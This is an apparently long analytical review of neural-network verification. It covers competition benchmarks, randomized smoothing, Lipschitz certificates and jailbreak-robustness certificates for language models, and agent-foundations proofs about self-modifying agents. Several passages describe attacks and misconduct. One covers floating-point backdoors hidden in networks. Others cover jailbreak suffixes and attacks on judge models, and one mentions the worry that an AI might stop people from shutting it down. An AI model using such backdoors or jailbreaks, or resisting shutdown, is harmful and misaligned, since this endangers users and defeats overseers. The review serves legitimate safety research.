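| Local robustness | 11 | 2,227 |
| Domain-specific | 6 | 428 |
| Mixed | 3 | 376 |
| Artificial problems for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 |
| Comparisons, judging by name | 2 | 100 |
| Unclassified | 5 | 295 |
| Total | 30 | 3,618 |

Local robustness accounts for 62% of the instances but only 37% of the benchmarks. Most of the difference comes from one benchmark, safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances. Every benchmark counts equally in a track's score, so the 37% figure is probably the better guide to what the competition rewards. Some of the classification is debatable. For example, LinearizeNN counts here as domain-specific because its inputs describe an aircraft's position, but it checks how well a simpler model approximates the network.

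The descriptions also show how a broad concern narrows when it is turned into a benchmark. The safeNLP benchmark is motivated by the worry that chatbots might give harmful medical advice or hide the fact that they are not human. It represents sentences as lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around several rewordings of each sentence. A verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives everything in the box the same label. This might help a filter recognise the question "Are you a robot?", but it doesn't check what the chatbot then replies.

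MetaRoom describes a robot whose camera moves, and gives a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the movement covered. Its specification replaces the actual sequence of views with a box that gives each of 5,376 pixel values its own range, so the verifier must also check images that no camera movement would produce.

The people who build verifiers have a large say in which benchmarks count, because a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team, which won the 2026 competition, proposed or helped propose seven of the 23 benchmarks with descriptions. All four benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0 ended up in the extended track, where just six of the thirteen tools appear in the ranking.

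This is weak evidence that robustness crowds out other work, because the new language had just appeared and the voters admitted benchmarks about power grids and drone stability to the regular track. The choice of instances is more informative. For a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image classifier, the designers discarded pictures for which a standard attack finds a violation or a simple verifier easily finds a proof. This is a sensible way to compare tools, but it selects instances because they are hard to prove, whether or not anyone needs the answer.

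### A collision takes more than one command

Domain-specific properties usually come closer to what people want. The engineers who designed ACAS Xu wrote its original properties. In VNN-LIB, the requirement to turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching becomes a range for each distance, angle and speed, with a condition on the five possible advisories.

But the system issues a new advisory every second. It chooses which of its 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same height. A sensible advisory may be followed by one that undoes it, and a property of a single output cannot rule this out.

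Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards from near-collisions. They took all the situations in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and divided them into small cells. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the system would have given the command needed to reach that cell. They repeated this until no positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

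Rounding the inputs to a grid left a finite number of cases, so Bak and Tran could run the networks on each one without having to bound what they compute. The method works for any kind of network, but only if it has few inputs, since the number of grid points multiplies with each additional input. It uncovered the near-collisions described earlier.

VNN-COMP still uses the single-output properties, of which Ladner and colleagues count ten and Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu instances correctly, proving 139 and finding violations in 47, which leaves little room for verifiers to improve on this benchmark. Even if the properties had held in all 186 instances, that would not have ruled out a collision between aircraft.

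Ordinary verifiers can prove properties of a whole sequence of decisions if someone supplies an invariant. In the benchmark Cersyve, the invariant comes from a second network, the safety certificate, which marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the next state after a marked one is also marked. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays within the limits forever, although the verifier has checked only one step. Cersyve combines the controller, the certificate and the physics into a single network, so the verification problem fits the format that ordinary verifiers accept. The benchmark's systems are small, with only two to six numbers describing each state.

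A benchmark on drone stability takes a similar approach. The equations of a drone's flight contain trigonometric functions, so the benchmark's world model is a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which means the verifier only has to handle ReLUs. A proof of stability is then about the approximation, and it applies to the drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

### What else could one ask about a picture?

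Alberti and colleagues criticise the focus on local robustness but also defend it with an argument like Bollig's point about pictures of dogs. For images and text, it is often impractical or impossible to write a functional specification, which gives the right output for each input, but local robustness is well defined for any input.

The benchmarks fit this explanation. All eleven in the local-robustness row concern images or sentences, while the six domain-specific ones have inputs whose meaning people know, such as speeds, angles and electrical loads. But a technical explanation fits equally well. Five of these six have at most six inputs, so a verifier can cover a wide range of situations by splitting that range into smaller parts. With thousands of pixels, it can generally cover only a small region. For images, local robustness is therefore both the property people can state and the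 one they can prove, so we can't tell from this pattern alone which consideration matters more.

Another benchmark, cGAN, goes beyond local robustness. It uses one network trained to generate pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, which is a functional requirement about pictures with only five inputs to consider. The check covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so people still have to judge how closely these resemble real ones. Even so, "impossible" is too strong a word for specifying such requirements, since the obstacle is often the lack of a model of how the pictures are produced.

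Without such a model, local robustness covers very little. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications ought to concern the inputs a network will meet in use, but that in most cases nobody can define this set precisely. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. In the vision-transformer benchmark, the radius is 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A picture falls outside the region if any one of its 3,072 colour values differs by more than one step. A second photograph of the same scene, taken a moment later, would almost certainly fall outside, and the proof would not apply to it. (Whether the region at least matches what an attacker might do is a separate dispute.)

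So the defence justifies starting with local robustness for image classifiers, but not treating the result as a guarantee about the pictures a network will be given. It also does not apply to aircraft or power grids, where people can write down what they want.

### From one input to every input

Global robustness drops the reference input and covers a whole input space. One cannot simply demand the same label for every pair of neighbouring inputs, because wherever two classes meet, some neighbours must get different labels. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, limit the change in a numerical output instead. A network N is (ε, δ)-globally robust for a chosen output if, for all inputs y and y′ in the space,

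|yᵢ − y′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i implies |N(y) − N(y′)| ≤ δ.

This is difficult because both of the inputs being compared now vary. The first example network, ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), always equals x1 − x2. Suppose x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 1. If neither changes by more than 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. A verifier that computes interval bounds for two copies of the network separately finds only that each output lies between −1 and 1, so the outputs might differ by 2. Tracking the difference between the copies gives a better bound. The quantity x1 − x2 changes by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so each ReLU changes by at most 0.2 and the output by at most 0.4. This bound is twice the true maximum, but much more useful than a bound of 2.

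Ordinary verifiers split on the sign of a ReLU's input. SABRE, a branch-and-bound tool by Fukuda and colleagues, splits on the sign of the difference between that input in two copies of the network. On 817 problems involving ACAS Xu and several image classifiers, it solved more problems in less time than methods that split on single neurons. SABRE is still incomplete, and Fukuda and colleagues consider the whole area much less explored than local robustness.

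Researchers changed the tool here because they wanted to verify global robustness. Their motivating example is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should lead to similar commands. Global robustness also covers inputs that nobody has collected. But it is still only a form of consistency. A cruise control that never brakes satisfies the definition with δ = 0, while one that rightly brakes hard when the gap to the car ahead becomes too short may violate it.

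### The network that actually runs

All these proofs are vulnerable to the mismatch described earlier between a network on real numbers and the rounded arithmetic of a computer. Szász and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit this mismatch, by constructing networks with a hidden backdoor that responds to the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic. Such a network can behave normally as a mathematical function but misclassify most inputs on a particular machine. A verifier that examines only the mathematical function cannot detect the backdoor.

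Even accidental rounding differences in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). One remedy is to verify the program that runs, but ONNX, the file format in which verifiers usually receive networks, doesn't record enough detail about the calculation. The few researchers who have tried this mostly describe the network as a C program and apply methods for verifying ordinary software.

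The competition has faced the same problem. In earlier years the organisers accepted a counterexample if it violated a property within a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool might prove the exact property while another found a violation of the relaxed one. Since 2026 a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools for claiming a proof.

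In VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues make explicit the assumption that a network computes with real numbers. Users can give the network's values an ordinary computer number type, in which case the query concerns the rounded calculation, or the special type "real". By choosing "real", they permit the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers and acknowledge that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues left it to users to accept this risk because they did not want to exclude the many existing verifiers that work this way.

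## How did small input changes come to define certified robustness?

Local robustness, the property that most neural-network verifiers check, became popular partly because it is hard to score a classifier on unlabelled images. Concern about changes too small to see dates back to 2013 work on image classifiers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Inputs designed to make a model err became known as adversarial examples. To measure how well a classifier handles them, researchers need the correct label for each new image, and asking people to provide it is slow and expensive.

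In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a way to score a classifier automatically on altered pictures. If a picture shows a cat, any picture close enough to it also shows a cat, so researchers can give the same label to every picture within a set distance of the original (a norm ball). Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls this a toy game and compares it to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient. He wanted the ball's radius to be as large as possible without changing the right label, so that the test would cover as many pictures as possible. He says it is a common misconception that the changes have to be invisible.

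Researchers hoped that solutions to the toy problem would also work on inputs that are harder to score. But according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, the best defences came from training a network directly on the score, and they did not carry over to other kinds of change. For example, the strongest classifier of handwritten digits resisted small changes to every pixel, but attackers could fool it with changes that were small by a different measure. Goodfellow noted that every certified defence of the time had the same weakness, because each covered only a particular norm ball.

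### What would an attacker do?

By 2018 many researchers were presenting the toy problem as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with much the same rules, in which an attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only by a limited distance. These rules form a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and abilities of the attacker that a defence should withstand. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, but found no compelling example.

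Real attackers can usually do more than make small changes to an input. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop the picture or add a wide border because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate the change. A spammer can create an image from scratch, so there is no original it has to resemble. A malware writer can change a program in any way that keeps it working.

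The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing one anyway.

Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change under any of the standard norms. Gilmer and colleagues tried conspicuous changes on the digit classifier mentioned above, which nobody had yet beaten within the limits it was designed for. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, typically within six attempts.

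If a classifier makes mistakes on unaltered pictures, an attacker can keep submitting such pictures until it misclassifies one. Many of the defences made these mistakes more common, which made this attack easier. Goodfellow gave the general warning in a slide titled "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball".

### From broken defences to certificates

The norm ball made labels easy to obtain, but testing a defence remained difficult because checking whether any picture in the ball fools a classifier requires searching an enormous space. Researchers would try a few search methods, find no such picture and announce that the classifier was robust. Then someone would find one with a better search. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that failed this way.

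This made proofs attractive. A certificate is a checkable guarantee that a property holds. Here the property is that no change below a stated size alters the prediction, and a better search for such changes cannot overturn the guarantee. But researchers took this property from the toy game. The concern therefore came before the proof technique, although people had already defined it in a way they chose because it was easy to score.

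The security motivation survived as well. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces its certified classifiers by mentioning self-driving cars, medical images and malware detection, then certifies norm balls around photographs. Gilmer and colleagues had explained eight years earlier that the norm ball doesn't describe the attacker in cases including malware. One would expect this mismatch between the motivation and the certified property from a streetlight effect.

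### A guarantee from noise

The verifiers of 2019 could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced a way to get a robustness guarantee without analysing the network. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and returns the most common label. This majority vote is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.

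The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Suppose the network answers "cat" for a proportion p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier answers "cat" for every picture whose straight-line (L2) distance from the original is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. The proof for two classes goes as follows.

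1. An attacker changes the picture x by δ. The noisy copies now form a cloud around x + δ instead of x. The vote stays the same if the network still answers "cat" for more than half of the cloud.
2. All we know about the network is that it answered "cat" for a proportion p of the old cloud. So consider the worst network for which this is true. It would give its other answers where the attacker's shift helps most, which is everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since a proportion p of the old cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
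3. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards this boundary by the length of δ. As long as the centre has not reached the boundary, more than half of the cloud is still on the "cat" side. This is the case whenever δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Earlier proofs, which used differential privacy and information theory, gave smaller radii for the same vote.

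Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying 50,000 pictures at that rate takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

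The guarantee also doesn't carry over exactly to a running system, because the theorem concerns the exact vote, while the system takes a limited sample and declines to answer if the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the system decline frequently by changing the input by slightly less than the certified radius.

A radius of 0.64 also allows only tiny changes when they are spread across a whole picture. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker could change a single value by 0.64 without affecting the vote. But a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all of them change by the same amount t, the distance is t × √150,528, or about 388t, so the guarantee holds only for t up to about 0.0017. One brightness step is about 0.0039, so the certificate does not cover making the whole picture one step brighter.

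### The noise determines the distance

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot certify anything beyond the ball, because for any longer shift, the vote changes for some network with the same p. The set of changes certifiable from Gaussian noise is therefore exactly an L2 ball. Its shape comes from the noise, which is spread equally in every direction, and not from what attackers do or what people see.

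Goodfellow had recommended against L2 the year before. In a set of handwritten digits (leaving out the 1s, which often look like 7s), the closest two pictures of different digits were a 4 and a 9, at an L2 distance of 2.83. A 4 and a noisy copy of it were 4.8 apart. An L2 limit loose enough to allow the noisy copy would therefore also allow some pictures to be changed into a different digit. Under the maximum norm, which measures the largest change in any single value, the noisy copy was closer to the original (0.3) than any two different digits were to each other (at least 0.76).

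Other noise gives other norms, as Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, showed. Suppose the noise in each value is equally likely to be anything between −λ and λ, so that the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. An attacker who changes one value by v shifts the cube sideways and pushes a fraction v/2λ of it outside its old position. If the attacker changes many values, the fraction is at most the sum of the changes divided by 2λ. At worst, the network answered "cat" for everything in the part that the cube has left and answers something else for everything in the part it has entered. The proportion of "cat" answers then falls by that fraction, and it stays above one half if

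|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d| < 2λ(p − ½).

This sum is the L1 distance, so cube-shaped noise certifies an L1 ball. With λ = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.8.

Yang and colleagues worked out which shape of noise is best for each norm when the vote is only just correct. It is a cube for L1 and a sphere for L2. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and certifies up to a given radius. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the cube raised certified accuracy at L1 radius 1.5 to 51%, from 24% with an earlier kind of noise. Up to a point, then, people can choose the distance they care about and fit the noise to it.

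That freedom largely ends at the maximum norm. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calls this norm the most standard threat model for adversarial examples. A common version lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255. Changing all 150,528 values in a picture by that much gives an L2 distance of about 12.2. To certify this with p = 0.9, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 9.5, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would hide the picture, and no network could reach p = 0.9 for the right label.

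Blum and colleagues proved that changing the noise doesn't solve the problem, because any noise that guarantees a fixed maximum-norm radius for every possible network must have variance that grows in proportion to d in almost all of the d values. Yang and colleagues proved that no smoothing method that uses only p can certify useful accuracy at a maximum-norm radius much above 1/√d. Certifying an L2 ball and dividing its radius by √d is therefore close to the best such a method can do. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about Gaussian noise.

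One way around these limits is to collect more information about the network than p, though the method Yang and colleagues cite for this was 100 times slower. Higher resolution also does less harm than the formulas imply. Cohen and colleagues observe that a larger version of the same picture tolerates more noise, because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same and the noise averages out. Going from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies √d by four, but if the picture also tolerates four times as much noise, the guarantee per pixel does not shrink.

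These negative results support formalisation, since nobody could have proved them about a vague idea of robustness. Even so, many researchers kept using the distance measure that their methods handle well. *LipNeXt* covers only L2. Other researchers convert guarantees from one distance measure to another. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits the best maximum-norm certificates to work that converts L2 guarantees from Gaussian smoothing.

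### How much can researchers certify now?

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at L2 radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Certifying a larger radius requires adding more noise to the pictures, which makes them harder to recognise. The classifier that did best at radius 3 labelled 44% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 67% for the one that did best at radius 0.5.

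The main alternative to smoothing limits how fast a network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If a network decides between two classes by the sign of a score f(x), the sign can't change within a distance of |f(x)|/K from x. This guarantee needs no sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a bound on K for the whole network, but for ordinary layers this bound is far too large to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that preserve distances, mainly orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input. Hu and colleagues found a more efficient way to train such matrices and scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters. They improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at L2 radius 1 by up to 8%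 over earlier networks of this kind.

So the definition stayed the same when the tool changed. This may be because people wanted L2 robustness for its own sake, but L2 also suits both tools. Rotations preserve straight-line distance but generally not the largest change in a single value. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of Lipschitz-constrained networks, also describes smoothing as another way of imposing a Lipschitz constraint. If p(x) is the proportion of votes for a class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ whatever the original network does, and Cohen's radius follows.

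Some of the highest recent certified accuracies are for L1 distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 85.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 and 81.0% at radius 3, against 59.4% and 29.2% for the method of Yang and colleagues. The new method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near each image. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because the new ones depend on how good that approximation is, while the older ones come from the network's own votes. *RRISE* also reduces sampling, by training a second network to predict the vote and then calibrating the predictions statistically.

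An L1 radius of 3 is still a small change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change spread equally across them can move each one by about a quarter of a brightness step. Certified accuracy has clearly improved, but only for changes much smaller than the cropping, borders and redrawn images that attackers use.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A larger radius can make a classifier worse, because the norm ball works as a test only if every picture in it has the same correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for pictures inside the ball that a human would label differently from the original but the classifier would not. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and classifiers that are too insensitive still answer "3".

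They tried this on a digit classifier with a proven accuracy of 87% for maximum-norm changes of up to 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, such changes can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which is often enough to erase part of one digit and draw part of another. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, and 40 people then labelled samples of the altered digits. The classifier agreed with them on 12% of the hand-edited digits, about as often as random guessing would. On 100 digits altered automatically, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the people on only 63%.

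The proof was correct, but the specification was wrong because it required the classifier to label a picture a 3 even after the picture had become a 5.

Other robust classifiers had similar trouble. When people saw an automatically altered picture as a different digit, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist small changes gave it between 8% and 27% of the time. Training for a smaller radius reduces the problem, but even networks trained for changes below 0.1 made this error more often than the undefended one.

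Tramèr and colleagues attribute the good performance of such classifiers on ordinary tests to the tidiness of the data. In a cleaned-up collection of digits, crude features such as the number of bright pixels can predict the label, because an 8 has a fairly typical number of them. A classifier that relies on these features is very stable and usually right, but it has not learned what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped somewhat, though classifiers trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended classifier.

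A distance that matches human judgement is hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had it and one labelled example of each class could classify any new picture by finding the nearest example. Local robustness was meant to avoid the difficulty of defining which pictures show a dog, but researchers face it again when they choose the region around each picture.

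For photographs, the danger is mostly in the future. Tramèr and colleagues show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while the ImageNet certificates above stop at 3. They expect the trade-off to appear once researchers can train strongly robust classifiers for photographs. In the meantime, certified accuracy at a larger radius isn't automatically better, and ranking classifiers by radius doesn't show how large the radius should be.

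### Why keep the toy problem?

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), with Goodfellow again a co-author, give the fullest defence of the norm ball in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They agree that this threat model is very limited and doesn't match real threats well. But they argue that without a stated threat model, a claim that a classifier is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker can simply replace the picture. With a precise limit, critics know what would count as a refutation. An attack that exceeds the limit may be worth publishing, but it does not break the defence.

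In the work on digits, the defender had stated a norm and a radius of 0.4, so Tramèr and colleagues could search exactly that region for pictures showing that it was wrong. They could not have tested a promise to resist "imperceptible" changes in this way.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that failure on the toy problem is informative, because a classifier that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail on realistic attacks, even though robustness to small changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks. This argument is convincing for radii at which the correct label stays the same. It is not convincing for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.4, because a perfect classifier would have to change its answer within that radius and would therefore be counted as failing.

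Worst cases are worth studying even where no attacker exists. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search might find it, and if strong searches find nothing, that is good evidence that chance events will not cause a failure either. A certificate gives stronger assurance, but only for the changes it covers.

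Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. This weakens the defence of studying it. Their co-authors Carlini and Tramèr had both helped to show the norm ball's flaws, but now miss its clarity. Research has moved on to language models, where people study "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and the judge can be wrong or can itself be attacked. There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker may type.

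Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work return to small, well-defined problems, arguing that researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving vague ones. They also present the opposing view, that the field has given up toy problems because it is finally dealing with real security. The record partly supports each side. Precise rules let people discover that 18 defences did not work, and such failures are harder to establish for jailbreaks. But the methods that improved the score on the norm ball did not generalise, so there is no particular reason to expect that solving a toy problem for language models would make the models safe.

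### Certificates for language models

Rando and colleagues explain why image classifiers needed a norm ball, which keeps the attacker's image close to the original. The right answer depends on the picture, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", it has made no error. A jailbreak is different because instructions for building a bomb are unwelcome whatever the user typed. In principle, one could require that no input at all produces them.

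People who want certificates for language models still limit the permitted change, because a proof has to cover every permitted input and the set of all texts is too large and varied for that. They can't reuse the limits from image models, because text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a long sentence.

One common choice is to permit word substitutions from a fixed list of near-synonyms. Like the radius for pictures, the list is meant to keep the correct label the same. It also makes the set of permitted texts finite, but a sentence of 20 words with five options for each still has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. Instead of checking them all, one can compute bounds on the network's output for a region that contains every version, or take a vote over random substitutions, much as in smoothing. The guarantee doesn't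 cover changes in word order or complete paraphrases, and its value depends on the list. If the list treats "cheap" and "inexpensive" as equivalent, the classifier has to ignore the difference even in a review where it matters.

Another choice is to let the attacker add a suffix of limited length to a harmful request, which can make the proof very simple. Suppose a filter recognises the request by itself, and the attacker may add up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The defender runs the filter on the whole text and on the 20 versions made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so the filter is certain to catch it.

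There are good non-mathematical reasons for this definition, since Rando and colleagues list strings of gibberish at the end of a request among the known attacks. But the definition also suits the proof well. If the attacker could insert 20 tokens anywhere to produce a 100-token text, the defender would have to check every way of deleting 20 tokens, or about 5 × 10²⁰ versions. Each additional version is also another chance for the filter to block something harmless. The guarantee assumes that the filter recognises the plain request, so it doesn't cover requests that the attacker rewords or splits into innocent-looking questions.

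When a language model works on structured data, the limit on input changes can more closely match what an attacker can do. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a detector of network attacks, and its theorem covers only changes to a named subset of the features that describe the traffic. Because the subset is small, converting the guarantee from L2 to the maximum norm shrinks it much less than it would for a photograph. Even so, an L2 radius of 0.05 guarantees robustness to changes of only about 0.010 to 0.013 per feature, while the attack considered changes features by up to 0.05. To be sure of covering that attack, the detector would need an L2 radius of 0.19 to 0.26, more than the 0.05 and 0.15 used in the evaluation.

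## Do proofs about self-modification and shutdown capture what was wanted?

Unlike robustness certificates, which concern networks that people can run and test, agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents, mostly concerns AI systems that nobody has built. Researchers in this field have long worried that an AI system might lose its good qualities when it rewrites itself, and that a capable system might stop people from switching it off. Both worries came before any method of proof, so we can trace how researchers turned them into definitions and what they did with those definitions when the proofs failed.

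### Trust as proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building agents much like themselves. If every agent in a sequence does this, the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The goals should repeat too, since a safe AI system is not much use if it builds an unsafe one.

The simplest formal version defines trust as provable correctness. An agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and building a successor counts as an action. All proofs use the same formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference.

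If the agent could list everything its successor will ever do, it could check each action separately, but then it would hardly need a successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, therefore insist on what they call the Vingean Principle: an account of trust must allow for successors whose actions the first agent cannot predict. The agent has to argue from the successor's design instead:

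1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The successor's design guarantees step 1. The agent has to prove step 2 inside T, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out, even though the agent already relies on T for everything else.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T also proves P, for any statement P. So if T proved step 2 for every action b, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, which is impossible if T proves only true statements. The agent therefore cannot use this route to approve a successor that relies on T, even an exact copy of itself.

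The proof of Löb's theorem uses diagonalisation, a technique that constructs a statement about itself.

1. Construct a statement L that means "if T proves L, then P".
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, and the two together give P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Joining this to step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
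4. That statement is L, so T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, and P follows.

One repair is to give each successor a weaker system. If T₂ consists of T₁ plus an axiom that everything T₁ proves is true, an agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the sequence of systems eventually ends. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* also notes that the known results for proof-based agents require a finite chain of successors. Another repair keeps the same system but weakens the guarantee, so that each agent proves only that nothing will go wrong for some unspecified finite number of steps.

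### Does anyone need the proof?

An obvious objection is that people want an agent's successor to behave well and the agent to have good grounds for expecting this, but don't care whether those grounds include a proof. In an online debate about the work, one critic pointed out that humans predict their own behaviour fairly well without proofs. He added that computer scientists routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for all programs. An agent could limit itself to modifications that are easy to analyse, for example by dividing possible states of the world into finitely many groups and checking how the modified agent moves between them.

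A defender replied that researchers had started from the idea that each modification should come with a proof. The obstacle, he said, arises when the modified agent will itself rely on proofs, and has nothing to do with the difficulty of analysing arbitrary programs. He also argued that only proofs give enough confidence, because a mind that rewrites itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals each time, will almost certainly lose them.

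This is a good reason to want near-certainty, but a proof does not automatically provide it. Like the proofs about collision avoidance, it would hold only as far as the agent accurately models itself and its surroundings. Another defender in the debate conceded that nobody wants the proofs for their own sake. He was interested in reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs are accurate", which people use constantly but no formal theory had yet captured.

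Proof-based agents also make mistakes that do not involve successors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it proves the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it takes the $5. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. With enough time to search, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour often doesn't help.

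This partly supports the critics. Someone who sees an agent refuse the $10 would conclude that proof search is a poor model of choice, and proof may also be a poor model of trust.

### From proof to probability

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, even though the answer is already fixed. A logical inductor assigns such probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer.

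Its definition treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. It requires that no trader who works out bets with a reasonable amount of computation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues explain that the definition cannot require more than this, because a bookmaker can always win some money from someone who knows less mathematics.

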